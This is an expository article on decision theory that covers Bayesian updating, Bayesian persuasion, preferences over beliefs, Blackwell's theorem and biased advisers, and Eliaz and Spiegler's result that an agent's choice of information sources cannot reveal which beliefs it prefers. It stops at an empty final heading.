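# What an agent's choice of information sources reveals about its preferences over beliefs

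## Information sources, Bayesian updating and utility over beliefs

Economists and decision theorists usually model an agent as caring about what happens to it and treat its beliefs only as a guide to action, so information has value only if it improves later decisions. In a smaller literature, dating from the early 1980s, the agent also has preferences over its own beliefs. A person may dread thinking that she is ill, or enjoy thinking that she is capable, regardless of what she will do about it. Such preferences are hard to observe directly, and a natural place to look for them is the agent's choice of information sources, such as the tests a patient accepts, the newspapers a reader buys or the advisers a manager consults.

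Suppose a doctor offers a patient a free and painless test whose result cannot change her treatment or her plans. If she cares only about what happens to her, the test is worth nothing to her, and she should be indifferent between taking it and declining it. If she would pay a little to see the result, or to avoid seeing it, then something besides later decisions matters to her, and the obvious candidate is what she will believe afterwards. *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) cites a medical study in which 46% of people who had given blood for a genetic test related to breast cancer declined to learn the result, though it might have helped them to act. How much a refusal reveals depends on how a test can change the beliefs of someone who reasons correctly, so the mathematics of updating has to come first.

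### One test in numbers

The patient is in one of two states, "ill" or "healthy". A state is simply one of the finitely many ways the world may be. Her prior, the probabilities she gives to the states before any report arrives, puts 0.2 on "ill" and 0.8 on "healthy". An information source is a rule that gives the probability of each report in each state, and a small table describes it completely:

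| State | Positive report | Negative report |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Healthy | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Each row sums to one. The table contains nothing about the patient, so two people with different priors can get the same report from the same source and form different beliefs. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) lists "signal", "information structure" and "Blackwell experiment" among the many names for such a table in the literature.

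After the report the patient holds a posterior, a revised set of probabilities over the states. Write p(s) for the prior probability of state s, and q(r | s) for the entry in the table that gives the probability of report r in state s. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability of s after report r as

z(s | r) = p(s) · q(r | s) / Pr(r),

where Pr(r), the overall probability of the report, is the sum of p(s) · q(r | s) over all states. The rule is easiest to see by counting. Of a thousand patients in her position, 200 are ill and 160 of them test positive. Another 800 are healthy and 40 of them test positive too. That makes 200 positive reports, 160 of them from people who are ill, so a positive report should move her from 0.2 to 0.8. The 800 negative reports include 40 from people who are ill, so a negative report should move her to 0.05.

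Before she takes the test, then, she faces a 0.2 chance of believing 0.8 and a 0.8 chance of believing 0.05. The average of the two is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2, which is where she started. This is no accident of the numbers. For any source and any state s, summing over the reports,

Σ Pr(r) · z(s | r) = Σ p(s) · q(r | s)
= p(s) · Σ q(r | s) = p(s).

The first line substitutes Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the report probabilities in each state sum to one. The average of a Bayesian agent's possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, therefore equals its prior. This result is called the martingale property.

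This average is based on the patient's own probabilities before the test. If she is ill, the test will on average raise her probability of illness to 0.65, and if she is healthy, it will on average lower it to about 0.09, so in either case it moves her towards the truth on average. But she does not know which case she is in, so she weights the two averages by 0.2 and 0.8, which gives 0.2 again. A Bayesian can therefore expect to learn something from a test, but not to be reassured by it on balance.

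She can, however, choose a test that will usually reassure her. Suppose a test detects a quarter of the people who are ill and never gives a false positive. With probability 0.95 she gets a negative report, and her probability of illness falls from 0.2 to about 0.16. With probability 0.05 she gets a positive report and is certain that she is ill. Good news is very likely but changes her belief only slightly, because it offsets bad news that is rare and changes her belief a lot.

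### Which beliefs a source can produce

The martingale property rules out a great many patterns of posteriors. It turns out to be the only thing that does. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, a paper on how one party can influence another by choosing what evidence she will see, call a set of posteriors with their probabilities "Bayes plausible" if it averages to the prior, and show that some source produces every such set. Their proof is a recipe. Give each desired posterior its own report r. Let t(r) be the probability with which that posterior should occur, and z(s | r) the probability it puts on state s. Then set

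q(r | s) = z(s | r) · t(r) / p(s).

For a given state, these entries sum to one exactly when the posteriors average to the prior, which is why the result has only that condition. Applying Bayes' rule to the entries gives back the original posteriors.

Suppose the patient wants a test that either rules out the illness or leaves her with a 0.5 probability of having it. Her posteriors must average to her prior of 0.2, so the posterior of 0.5 must occur with probability 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a positive report is then 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 1 if she is ill and 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.25 if she is healthy. This test, called the cautious test below, detects every case and gives false positives to a quarter of healthy people.

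This still leaves considerable freedom. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor chooses the investigation but must report its findings honestly. The judge initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to guilt and convicts if it is at least 0.5. If the investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when he is innocent, the judge's probability of guilt rises to 0.5 with probability 0.6 and falls to 0 otherwise. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and reasons correctly throughout.

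Choosing a source at a given prior therefore means choosing a lottery over posteriors, and the agent may pick any lottery whose mean equals the prior. Eliaz and Spiegler compare this with gambling. The prior is like a gambler's initial wealth, the posterior is like her final wealth, and every information source is like a fair bet, which leaves her wealth unchanged on average. She can choose long odds or short ones, or decline to bet.

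### Utility over beliefs

The idea that agents value beliefs themselves goes back at least to Akerlof and Dickens's *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), which Eliaz and Spiegler take to be probably the first such model in economics. In that paper, people can act on a preference over beliefs by talking themselves into a belief or by "selecting sources of information likely to confirm 'desired' beliefs". Caplin and Leahy's *Psychological Expected Utility* (2001) drops self-persuasion and focuses on anticipatory feelings such as anxiety and hope. In its two-period model, the agent's feelings in the first period depend partly on the probabilities it then assigns to second-period outcomes. For example, a patient waiting for an operation is better or worse off today because of what she expects tomorrow. Her belief responds to the information she receives, and she cannot simply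 choose it.

For an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and influences its beliefs only through its choice of sources, this takes a simple form. Let u(z) be the agent's utility from holding posterior z. The value of a source is the average utility of the posteriors it may produce:

value = Σ Pr(r) · u(z after report r).

With two states, one number describes a posterior, so let z now be the probability of illness. The patient takes the original test if 0.2 · u(0.8) + 0.8 · u(0.05) is greater than u(0.2), her utility from keeping her current belief. This condition assumes that she weighs feelings by their probabilities, as people weigh money or health in expected-utility theory. It also assumes that u depends only on her final belief, so a belief of 0.05 feels the same to someone who feared the worst as to someone who never worried. The model therefore does not fit a patient who mostly enjoys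 the relief of an improvement.

The table below works out the choice for three patients. Full information means a source whose report always identifies the state.

| Option | Possible posteriors (chance of each) | u(z) = −z² | u(z) = −z | u(z) = (1 − z)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.2 (certain) | −0.04 | −0.20 | 0.64 |
| Cautious test | 0.5 (0.4) or 0 (0.6) | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| Original test | 0.8 (0.2) or 0.05 (0.8) | −0.13 | −0.20 | 0.73 |
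| Full information | 1 (0.2) or 0 (0.8) | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

All three utility functions fall as z rises, so each patient would rather believe she is healthy. Yet the patient with −z² refuses every test, the patient with (1 − z)² wants as much information as she can get, and the patient with −z is indifferent. Their choices differ because their utility functions curve differently. Every source leaves the average belief at 0.2, so a utility that is linear in z has the same expected value whichever source she chooses.

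The general rule can be seen on a graph of u against the probability of illness, which runs from 0 to 1. A straight line joins the points on the curve at 0.05 and 0.8. At 0.2, the height of this line is the value of the original test, and the height of the curve is the value of no test. If u is concave, the curve arches above the line and the patient prefers not to know. If u is convex, the curve sags below the line and she prefers to know. The same comparison, known as Jensen's inequality, works for any number of reports and states.

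Full information moves every posterior to 0 or 1, so agents with concave u rank it last and agents with convex u rank it first. Eliaz and Spiegler show that if one two-report test is more accurate than another in both states, its posteriors lie further apart on both sides, and an agent with concave u likes it less. But the cautious test has posteriors of 0 and 0.5 and the original test has posteriors of 0.05 and 0.8, so neither pair encloses the other, and two patients with different concave u may well disagree about which test is worse. Blackwell's theorem identifies the pairs of sources that all agents with concave u rank the same way.

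The function u need not curve the same way throughout. A patient might be at ease at beliefs below some threshold and miserable above it, and the best source is then often partly informative. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the general solution for their persuader, and they note that agents with preferences over their own beliefs pose a closely related problem. The solution can be pictured as a string stretched tightly over the graph of u. The string's height at the prior is the highest expected utility that any source can deliver. If the string touches the graph there, no source is better than learning nothing. In their prosecutor example, the graph is flat at 0 until the judge's belief reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1. The string runs straight from the corner at 0 to the top of the jump, so the prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge with a belief of either 0 or 0.5.

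A Bayesian agent's choice of source depends on the curvature of u. She can choose a source that is likely to move her belief slightly in the direction she prefers, but she knows that it also carries a small risk of severe disappointment. Whether she accepts that risk depends on how u curves between the two posteriors. This is hard to square with Akerlof and Dickens's description of people seeking confirmation of desired beliefs, which sounds as if the choice depends on which beliefs the agent likes better, that is, on whether u rises or falls.

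### Rationalising choices and identifying preferences

It is easy to confuse the claim that a preference over beliefs could explain the refusal of the test with the claim that the refusal shows what that preference is.

A utility function rationalises a set of choices if an agent maximising it would make them. Eliaz and Spiegler apply a demanding version of this, in which a single u must reproduce the agent's ranking of every pair of sources at every prior. Even so, passing the test does not establish that the agent has feelings about its beliefs. Take someone who is emotionally neutral and simply wants to choose well after seeing the report. For each posterior z, let u(z) be the expected payoff of the best action available to her at z. Maximising the average of that u reproduces her choices of source exactly, although the function only records how useful her beliefs are. They show further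 that the same device absorbs any mixture of practical and emotional motives, since u(z) can stand for the best an agent can do at z when states, actions and beliefs all matter to it. The mathematics thus loses nothing by working with beliefs alone, but it also cannot tell dread from practicality. This is the reason for imagining a test with no bearing on treatment. With the practical motive gone, a neutral patient has a straight-line u, and a strict preference either way has to come from somewhere else. (It might still come from somewhere other than her feelings about her beliefs, if for instance she does not trust the doctor's assurance that nothing hangs on the result.)

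Choices identify a preference only if every utility function that rationalises them agrees on it. By that standard a single refusal identifies rather little. If the patient pays to avoid the original test, and feelings about her beliefs are the whole explanation, then any u that fits must satisfy

u(0.2) > 0.2 · u(0.8) + 0.8 · u(0.05).

The function −z² satisfies this, and a patient with that function would always refuse every test. A function that equals −z² up to 0.8 and is convex from there on also satisfies it, but a patient with that function would welcome some tests once she thought it 90% likely that she was ill. We could distinguish the two functions by observing her choices at other priors, with other tests on offer.

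Eliaz and Spiegler proved that observations of this kind cannot identify the whole function, however many there are. Two agents with opposite views of which state is the good one may rank every pair of sources the same way at every prior. An onlooker therefore cannot tell from these rankings whether an agent would rather believe herself healthy or ill, which is what the onlooker most wants to know.

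## More informative sources and the value of information for decisions

To judge what a choice of source reveals, an observer needs to know how an agent with no preferences over her beliefs would choose. Such an agent wants a report only to help with a later decision, and the gain she expects from deciding better is the source's instrumental value. Her choices can be hard to distinguish from those of agents who do care about their beliefs. She always welcomes more information, but so do many agents who enjoy knowing things, and she may have good reason to consult a source that looks biased.

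### Adding noise to a source

Suppose two states are equally likely and a test gives the correct report 90% of the time in either state. The laboratory sends results by letter, and a clerk reverses the result in a quarter of the letters, chosen at random. A letter is correct if the test was right and the clerk left the result alone, which has probability 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. It is also correct if the test was wrong and the clerk reversed the result, which has probability 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The letters are therefore as informative as a test that is 70% accurate.

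The letter is a garbling of the test, meaning a source that someone could produce by adding noise to another source's reports. The clerk does not know the state, so the noise can depend on the original report but on nothing else. Azrieli and Lehrer (2004), in *The Value of a Stochastic Information Structure*, write this as a matrix product. Let M be the table of the original source, with a row for each state and a column for each report, and let C give the probability of each new report after each old one. The garbling is then MC. With a semicolon marking the start of a new row, the clerk's letters are

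(0.90, 0.10; 0.10, 0.90) × (0.75, 0.25; 0.25, 0.75) = (0.70, 0.30; 0.30, 0.70).

Source A is more informative than source B if B is a garbling of A. This way of comparing sources is called the Blackwell order, after the statistician David Blackwell.

The agent would assign state 1 a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 if she saw the test result, but she assigns it 0.7 or 0.3 after reading the letter. When she opens a positive letter, there is a 75% chance that the test was positive, so her belief is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Similarly, every posterior that a garbling can produce is a weighted average of posteriors that the original would have produced.

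### Blackwell's theorem

In papers of 1951 and 1953, Blackwell proved that three ways of comparing source A with source B always agree:

1. B is a garbling of A.
2. Whatever the prior, A spreads the posteriors out more than B does, in the sense that every convex function of the posterior has at least as high an average under A.
3. In every decision problem, an agent does at least as well with A as with B.

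*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the theorem together with two further equivalent conditions. The proof can show that 1 implies 2, 2 implies 3, and 3 implies 1.

The first step follows again from Jensen's inequality, because the letter's posteriors are averages of the test's. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) sets out this step for two states. The second step holds because the payoff of the best available action is a convex function of belief, as the next example shows. We can also see directly that garbling cannot help, because anyone who has the test can garble its results herself, as the careless clerk does, and so achieve whatever she could with the letters.

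The implication from 3 to 1 is more surprising. It means that if no added noise turns A into B, then some agent in some situation strictly prefers B. To find such an agent, we start with all the sources we can make by garbling A. They form a convex set, because a mixture of two noise rules is itself a noise rule. If B lies outside this set, a plane separates it from the set. That is, we can assign a weight to each pair of a state and a report of B so that the weighted sum of the entries in B's table is larger than the same sum for any garbling of A.

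Now let the available actions be B's reports, and let each action's payoff in a state be the corresponding weight divided by the state's prior probability. An agent with B takes the action that matches the report, so her expected payoff is B's weighted sum. An agent with A must use some rule, possibly random, to choose an action based on A's report. Any such rule garbles A, so her expected payoff is lower than with B.

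The second condition also covers agents who dislike information. If u is concave, then −u is convex, so at every prior, an agent with concave u likes a garbling at least as much as the original.

### Decision problems and convex utility

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, work through a small decision problem with two states. With names added for the actions and the states renumbered, the payoffs are:

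| Action | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 3 |
| Safe | 2 | 2 |
| Right | 2.5 | 0 |

Let z be the probability of state 1. The expected payoffs are 3(1 − z) for Left, 2 for Safe and 2.5z for Right. Each is linear in z because a fixed action pays a fixed amount in each state. The agent takes the best action at her belief, so her expected payoff is the maximum of the three lines. Left is best up to z = 1/3, Safe between 1/3 and 4/5, and Right beyond 4/5. The maximum of several straight lines is always convex, and this one has kinks at 1/3 and 4/5, where the best action changes.

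At even odds, the agent chooses Safe and gets 2. The 90% test moves her belief to 0.1, where Left gives 2.7, or to 0.9, where Right gives 2.25. The average is 2.475, so the test is worth 0.475. The letters move her belief to 0.3 or 0.7. Left gives 2.1 at 0.3, but Safe is still best at 0.7, so the letters are worth only 0.05. A 60% test would move her belief to 0.4 or 0.6 and would be worth nothing, since she would choose Safe either way. De Lara and Gossner prove that, in general, information has positive value exactly when some report would make a currently optimal action no longer optimal.

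How much an agent values information thus depends on her options. Without Safe, her payoff at even odds would fall to 1.5, but the 90% test would still raise it to 2.475. The test would then be worth 0.975, about twice as much as before, though her attitude to knowledge has not changed. In *Making Information More Valuable*, Whitmeyer (2022) shows that a change in the decision problem raises the value of every source at every prior exactly when it makes the payoff curve more convex. Withdrawing Safe does not meet this condition. An agent whose prior is 1/3 could use a weak test to choose between Left and Safe, but she has no use for that test once Safe is gone.

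Conversely, any smooth convex u gives the best expected payoff at each belief in some decision problem. That problem has one action for each tangent to u. Each tangent is a straight line, so it can serve as the action's expected payoff, with its heights at z = 1 and z = 0 as the payoffs in the two states. A convex curve never falls below its tangents and touches each of them, so the best action at every belief has an expected payoff of exactly u. Azrieli and Lehrer use this construction for any finite number of states.

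For u(z) = z², the tangent at r has height 2rz − r². This is a forecasting task. The agent announces a probability r for some event, and receives 2r − r² if the event happens and −r² if it does not. An announcement of 0.7, for example, pays 0.91 or −0.49. Her expected payoff at belief z is

z(2r − r²) + (1 − z)(−r²) = 2rz − r² = z² − (z − r)².

She does best by announcing what she believes, which gives her an expected payoff of z². Up to a factor of scale, this task is nearly the Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts. Frankel and Kamenica (2019) use the Brier score as one of their main examples in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*. It penalises a forecast r by (1 − r)² if the event happens and by r² if it does not. The task above pays 1 more than the Brier score when the event happens, whatever she announces, so she has the same reasons to seek information in both tasks.

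The construction can fail at the edges of the set of beliefs. Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine (2023), in *On Concave Functions over Lotteries*, point out that entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory, becomes infinitely steep as a belief approaches certainty, so it has no ordinary tangent there. They also construct a continuous function, with three states, for which some beliefs have no best action, and they use it to correct a theorem of Frankel and Kamenica. But any continuous convex u is still the least upper bound of a family of straight lines, so there is a decision problem in which the agent can at least get as close to u as she likes.

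So choosing the more informative source never proves curiosity on its own, however strong the preference. The patient with u(z) = (1 − z)² in the earlier table ranked full information first even though she could do nothing with it. Her utility is z² plus the linear term 1 − 2z, and a linear term has the same average under every source. A forecaster who has no feelings about her beliefs and wants information only for a task would therefore rank all tests exactly as the patient does, and would give up the same amount of utility for each. To infer curiosity, an observer must also know from other evidence that nothing the agent might do depends on the report.

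But no decision problem of this kind can produce a strict preference for a garbling. An agent with this preference may dread the truth, or she may have other reasons for declining free information.

### Biased advisers

Blackwell's order leaves many pairs of sources unranked. Consider two advisers. The eager adviser always recommends acting in state 1, but also recommends it half the time in state 2. The reluctant adviser never recommends acting in state 2, but recommends it only half the time in state 1. At even odds, they can leave the agent with these beliefs:

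| Adviser | Recommends acting (chance) | Probability of state 1 | Recommends not acting (chance) | Probability of state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reluctant | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1/3 |

Neither source is a garbling of the other. A garbling's posteriors are weighted averages of the original's posteriors, but no weighted average of 2/3 and 0 equals 1, and no weighted average of 1 and 1/3 equals 0.

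Suppose acting yields 1 in state 1 and −4 in state 2, and not acting yields 0. The agent should act only if z − 4(1 − z) is positive, which means her belief z in state 1 must be above 0.8. The eager adviser can raise her belief no further than 2/3, so his advice is useless to her. The reluctant adviser makes her certain of state 1 a quarter of the time, and she then gains 1, so his advice is worth 0.25. If acting instead yields 1 in state 2 and −4 in state 1, the eager adviser's advice is worth 0.25 and the reluctant adviser's is worth nothing.

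In the first of these choices, the agent is at even odds and already inclined not to act. She rejects an adviser who would contradict her three times out of four and hires a more reluctant one who will agree with her just as often, because only the reluctant adviser can change her decision. She has no wish to hear any particular answer, though an onlooker could easily mistake her choice for the selection of confirming sources that Akerlof and Dickens described.

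In a 1985 article in *The Journal of Politics*, Calvert argued that under certain reasonable circumstances a rational decision-maker should selectively seek biased advice, even if it is no cheaper and has no appeal of its own. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the idea to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to a proposal's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. This is particularly important for leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes.

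This does not justify every biased source, since an adviser who said "do not act" in every state would be useless for any decision. The reluctant adviser is valuable because he sometimes departs from his usual advice, and because acting in the wrong state does so much harm. An observer who knows the stakes can check whether a preference for one-sided sources fits them. Otherwise, almost any preference for one unranked source over another might have a practical motive.

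A source that removes more uncertainty on average can still be worse for some decisions. Azrieli and Lehrer give an example with two equally likely states. The first source reveals the state with probability 5/12 and otherwise leaves the probability of state 1 at 3/7. The second is a test with 75% accuracy in each state. The first leaves less entropy on average, about 0.57 bits against 0.81, but it is not more informative in Blackwell's sense. By Blackwell's theorem, the second must therefore be better for some decision. Suppose the agent can take an action that pays 4 in state 1 and −3 in state 2, or do nothing and get 0. The agent's expected payoff is 1 with the first source and 1.125 with the second.

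### Working back from the ranking to the decision

If the stakes determine how an agent ranks sources, the ranking should reveal something about the stakes. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, asks how much. His observer knows the states and knows that the agent is a Bayesian who maximises expected utility. The observer also knows that only finitely many actions are undominated, meaning that each is the single best choice at some belief, but does not know what the actions are or how much utility they yield.

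Whitmeyer's first result is that finitely many comparisons between sources can reveal how many undominated actions there are and at which beliefs each is best. The proof uses the shape of the payoff curve, which is straight where one action remains best and has a kink where the best action changes. A source therefore has value if and only if it spreads beliefs across a kink.

In the problem with Left, Safe and Right, an agent at even odds would be indifferent between learning nothing and a source that moves her to either 1/3 or 4/5. The curve is therefore straight between those beliefs, and a single action is best throughout that range. The observer can check the range from 0 to 1/3 by taking a source that can produce posteriors of 0, 1/3 and some higher value, chosen so that they average to even odds, and merging the reports that lead to 0 and 1/3. If the agent is indifferent to the merger,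 one action is best across that range as well. A similar comparison covers the range from 4/5 to 1.

The observer must still rule out that two neighbouring ranges share the same best action. He takes a source with a report that leaves the agent's belief at exactly 1/3, and splits that report into two, one that leaves her belief slightly below 1/3 and one that leaves it slightly above. If she strictly prefers the source with the split report, the best action changes at 1/3. He then runs the same check at 4/5, so three indifferences and two strict preferences are enough to identify where the best action changes.

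Rankings alone do not determine the size of the stakes, because the agent would rank all sources the same way if every payoff doubled. Whitmeyer shows that a few measured utility differences between sources are enough to determine it. He first sets the payoff of one action to zero in every state, which is allowed because adding the same amount to every action's payoff in a state does not change the value of information. The payoff of the neighbouring action must then be zero where the two ranges meet, so only its steepness is unknown, and one measured difference gives an equation for it.

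The numbers from the earlier example show how this works. Set Left to zero. Safe must then be worth s(z − 1/3) for some unknown s. The observer learns that the letters, which move the agent to 0.3 or 0.7, are worth 0.05 to her, so

0.5 · s(0.7 − 1/3) − s(0.5 − 1/3) = s/60 = 0.05,

which gives s = 3. Safe is therefore worth 3z − 1. Beyond 4/5 the curve must be 3z − 1 + k(z − 0.8) for some unknown k. The 90% test is worth 0.475, and the equation for it is 0.35 + 0.05k = 0.475, so k = 2.5.

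The observer has recovered payoffs for Safe of 2 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, for Right of 2.5 and −3, and for Left of 0 in both. The true payoffs in state 2 are all higher by 3. This difference is a state constant, an amount of utility the agent gets in a state regardless of what it learns or does, and the observer could not have inferred it from any choice of source.

Whitmeyer proves that for each decision problem there exists a finite set of comparisons that reveals it, but the right comparisons depend on where the kinks are, which is what an observer is trying to find out. The observer also needs exact indifferences, which people's choices seldom provide. Measuring utility differences is even harder, because the amount an agent will pay for a source is a fair measure only if she values each extra unit of money equally.

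A deeper limitation is that the method assumes there is a decision problem to find. Someone with no decision to make would produce the same data if they felt calm below a probability of 1/3 and their feelings followed the same curve above it.

The observer does not even need to know the agent's prior. The reason is visible in the formula for the payoff she expects from a source,

Σ (over reports r) max (over actions a) Σ (over states s) p(s) · q(r | s) · v(a, s),

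where v(a, s) is what action a pays in state s. The prior p(s) and the payoff v(a, s) enter only as a product. An agent who thinks a state half as likely but has twice as much at stake in it values every source in the same way. Whitmeyer proves accordingly that the observer can find the utility value of every source without knowing the prior. However, this also means that he cannot tell from those values alone whether the agent is worried about a state because she thinks it likely or because a mistake there would be costly.

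Separating beliefs from stakes requires richer data. Jakobsen (2017), in *Dynamic (In)Consistency and the Value of Information*, studies two people. The first ranks sources, and the second sees the report and chooses from a menu. A hospital manager might choose the tests, and a doctor the treatments. The observer sees how the first person ranks all sources for every possible menu, and what the second person chooses after each report. Jakobsen proves that these observations identify both people's tastes and beliefs, and gives simple conditions for testing whether the two share a prior, preferences, or both.

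The two people may disagree, so the first may rank a garbling above the original. If the manager thinks treatment is worthwhile only above a probability of 0.8 but the doctor treats above 0.5, the manager may well want to withhold a test that would raise the doctor's probability to 0.7. Jakobsen's data cover every menu and every source, which is far more than any real observer is likely to have.

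### Choices that no decision could explain

The previous results assume that the agent has a decision to make. Other research examines what could show that she has none. Gilboa and Lehrer (1991), in *The Value of Information*, studied sources without noise, which sort the states into groups and report which group contains the true state. For example, a sensor might report only whether a number is odd or even. They asked which ways of assigning values to all such sources could come from a single decision problem.

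Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, restate the answer as two conditions. The first is that the value of a source must be a sum over its groups, where each group B contributes an amount w(B) that does not depend on how the source sorts the remaining states. This is necessary because the agent picks the best action for each group separately, and w(B) is the payoff from that action, weighted by the probabilities of the states in B.

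The second condition is that, for every group B, w(B) can be divided among B's states so that the shares in any smaller group T within B add up to no more than w(T). To see why a decision-maker satisfies it, let a be her best action for B, and let each state's share be what a contributes in that state. The shares add up to w(B). If she learned that the state was in T, she could still choose a, so w(T) is at least the sum of the shares in T. The condition implies that splitting a group in two never lowers the total value. Conversely, any set of values that satisfies both conditions fits some decision.

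Azrieli and Lehrer extend the characterisation to noisy sources, again with two conditions. The value of a source must be the average of some function of the posteriors it produces, and merging several reports into one must never raise that value. The first condition implies that the loss from merging two reports does not depend on the source's other reports.

Any agent with utility over beliefs also satisfies the first condition, so only the second can distinguish her from a decision-maker. It does so only if her u is concave somewhere, because she then values some merger, which no decision problem can explain. If her u is convex everywhere, she satisfies both conditions, even if she really seeks information for the pleasure of knowing.

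These theorems assume that the observer knows a utility value for every possible source, but real data are usually a short list of choices. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) provides a test for such data. The test fixes a prior and takes a finite list of strict preferences between sources. It checks whether the list fits a preference that never ranks a source below one of its garblings and is convex, which means that a random choice between two sources is never worse than both of them.

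A preference of this kind exists exactly when every group of chosen sources includes at least one that meets this condition: no source the agent rejected in its favour is at least as informative as any random mixture of the group. A single choice is therefore enough to refute the hypothesis if and only if the rejected source was at least as informative as the chosen one.

With several choices, the test can find conflicts that no single choice reveals. Suppose the agent can consult the eager adviser, consult the reluctant one, or toss a coin to decide between them. It might be reasonable for her to strictly prefer the eager adviser to the coin toss, or to prefer the reluctant adviser to it. But the two preferences together fail the test, because a coin toss cannot be worse than both of its outcomes. The number of groups to check grows very quickly with the number of choices, but Quah and Tang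 give an algorithm that needs no more rounds than there are chosen sources.

Choices that pass the test may not fit any single decision problem. Quah and Tang prove that they fit an agent who has finitely many decision problems in mind and judges each source by its lowest value across them. Suppose the agent does not know which of the two decisions about acting described earlier she will face. Each adviser is worth 0.25 for one decision and nothing for the other, so the lowest value of each is zero. The coin toss is worth 0.125 for either decision, so she strictly prefers it to both advisers. Her choices pass the test, but no single decision problem explains them, because in any one problem the coin toss is worth the average of the two advisers and cannot be worth more than both.

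## Why opposite preferences over beliefs can produce the same choices

Suppose Ann and Ben each give state 1 a probability of 0.5, and let z be the probability they give it after consulting a source. Ann's utility from her belief is u(z) = 2z − z². This rises all the way from 0 to 1, so she is happiest when she is certain of state 1. Ben's is v(z) = −z², which falls all the way, so he is happiest when he is certain of state 2. Neither has a decision to make. Their average utilities from three options are:

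| Option | Possible posteriors (chance of each) | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source | 0.5 (certain) | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 80% accurate test | 0.8 (0.5) or 0.2 (0.5) | 0.66 | −0.34 |
| Full information | 1 (0.5) or 0 (0.5) | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Ann and Ben both lose 0.09 from the test and 0.25 from full information, so they would refuse the same sources and give up the same amount of utility to avoid them, even though they prefer opposite beliefs. Their choices match because Ann's utility is Ben's plus 2z. Every source leaves the average of z at 0.5, so the 2z term adds 1 to Ann's expected utility whichever source she chooses.

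### The proposition and its proof

Eliaz and Spiegler's first proposition extends this to any number of states under three assumptions. First, the agent values a source by the average utility of the posteriors it may produce, where utility is a single function u of the final belief. Second, the agent updates by Bayes' rule and expects to do so. Third, the observer sees only the agent's choices among sources, though possibly at every prior.

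Suppose u rationalises all of these choices, and let z₁, …, zₙ be the probabilities that posterior z puts on the n states. Pick any numbers c₁, …, cₙ and write c·z for the sum c₁z₁ + … + cₙzₙ. Then v(z) = u(z) − c·z rationalises the same choices. To prove it, take the average of v over a source's reports:

Σ Pr(r) · v(z after r) = Σ Pr(r) · u(z after r) − c · Σ Pr(r) · (z after r)
= Σ Pr(r) · u(z after r) − c·p.

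The first line splits an average of differences into a difference of averages, and this step requires expected utility. The second line uses the martingale property. The amount c·p depends on the prior, which the agent cannot choose, and is the same for every source, so subtracting it from each source's value does not change their order.

Since the numbers c₁, …, cₙ can be as large as we like, they can reverse the agent's ranking of any two certainties. With two states and a smooth, increasing u, Eliaz and Spiegler reverse the whole ranking of beliefs by subtracting kz from u, where k is twice the steepest slope of u. Ann's u is 2z − z², and its steepest slope is 2, so subtracting 4z gives −2z − z², which always falls as z rises.

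### Newspaper readers and patients

Eliaz and Spiegler illustrate the result with two newspaper readers. Ann would like the left's view of the world to be correct, and Ben would like the right's view to be correct. We would expect them to buy different papers. Let z be the probability a reader assigns to the left being correct, and suppose that both readers start at z = 0.6.

A left-leaning newspaper prints everything that supports the left and only some of what supports the right. In the simplest version, it gives a single verdict, as the eager adviser does. It always reports "left" when the left is correct, and it also reports "left" half the time when the right is correct. A right-leaning newspaper does the reverse, like the reluctant adviser.

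| Option | Possible posteriors (chance of each) | Ann | Ben | Loss to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No paper | 0.6 (certain) | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Right-leaning | 1 (0.3) or 0.43 (0.7) | 0.77 | −0.43 | 0.07 |
| Left-leaning | 0.75 (0.8) or 0 (0.2) | 0.75 | −0.45 | 0.09 |
| Full information | 1 (0.6) or 0 (0.4) | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.24 |

If Ann and Ben must take one of the two partisan papers, both choose the right-leaning one. The left-leaning paper would please Ann four times out of five, but only by raising her belief from 0.6 to 0.75. The rest of the time it would lower her belief to 0, leaving her no hope. Ben dislikes the same paper because his displeasure at the frequent small rise outweighs his pleasure at the rare fall to 0. Someone who saw both choose the right-leaning paper might well call Ann open-minded and Ben a partisan.

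If their prior were 0.4 instead, both would take the left-leaning paper, and at 0.5 neither would care which they got. So when leftists and rightists read different papers, under this model the difference cannot come from which side they want to be correct. Unless one of the premises is false, they must have different priors, differently curved utilities, or different uses for the papers.

Eliaz and Spiegler make the same criticism of two models of patients, Kőszegi's *Health Anxiety and Patient Behavior* (2003) and Caplin and Leahy's *The Supply of Information by a Concerned Expert* (2004). A patient may face either a short life of good quality or a long life of poor quality, and an outsider cannot guess which she hopes for. Her choice of medical tests may not reveal it either, because in both models a patient who prefers to believe in the short, good life can choose exactly the same tests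 as a patient with the opposite preference.

Caplin and Leahy study a different problem, in which a doctor must decide whether to reveal a patient's state of health. Some patients want their posterior to stay as close as possible to their prior, and others want it to move as far as possible. These preferences differ in curvature, and choices among tests can reveal that difference.

### What a complete ranking reveals

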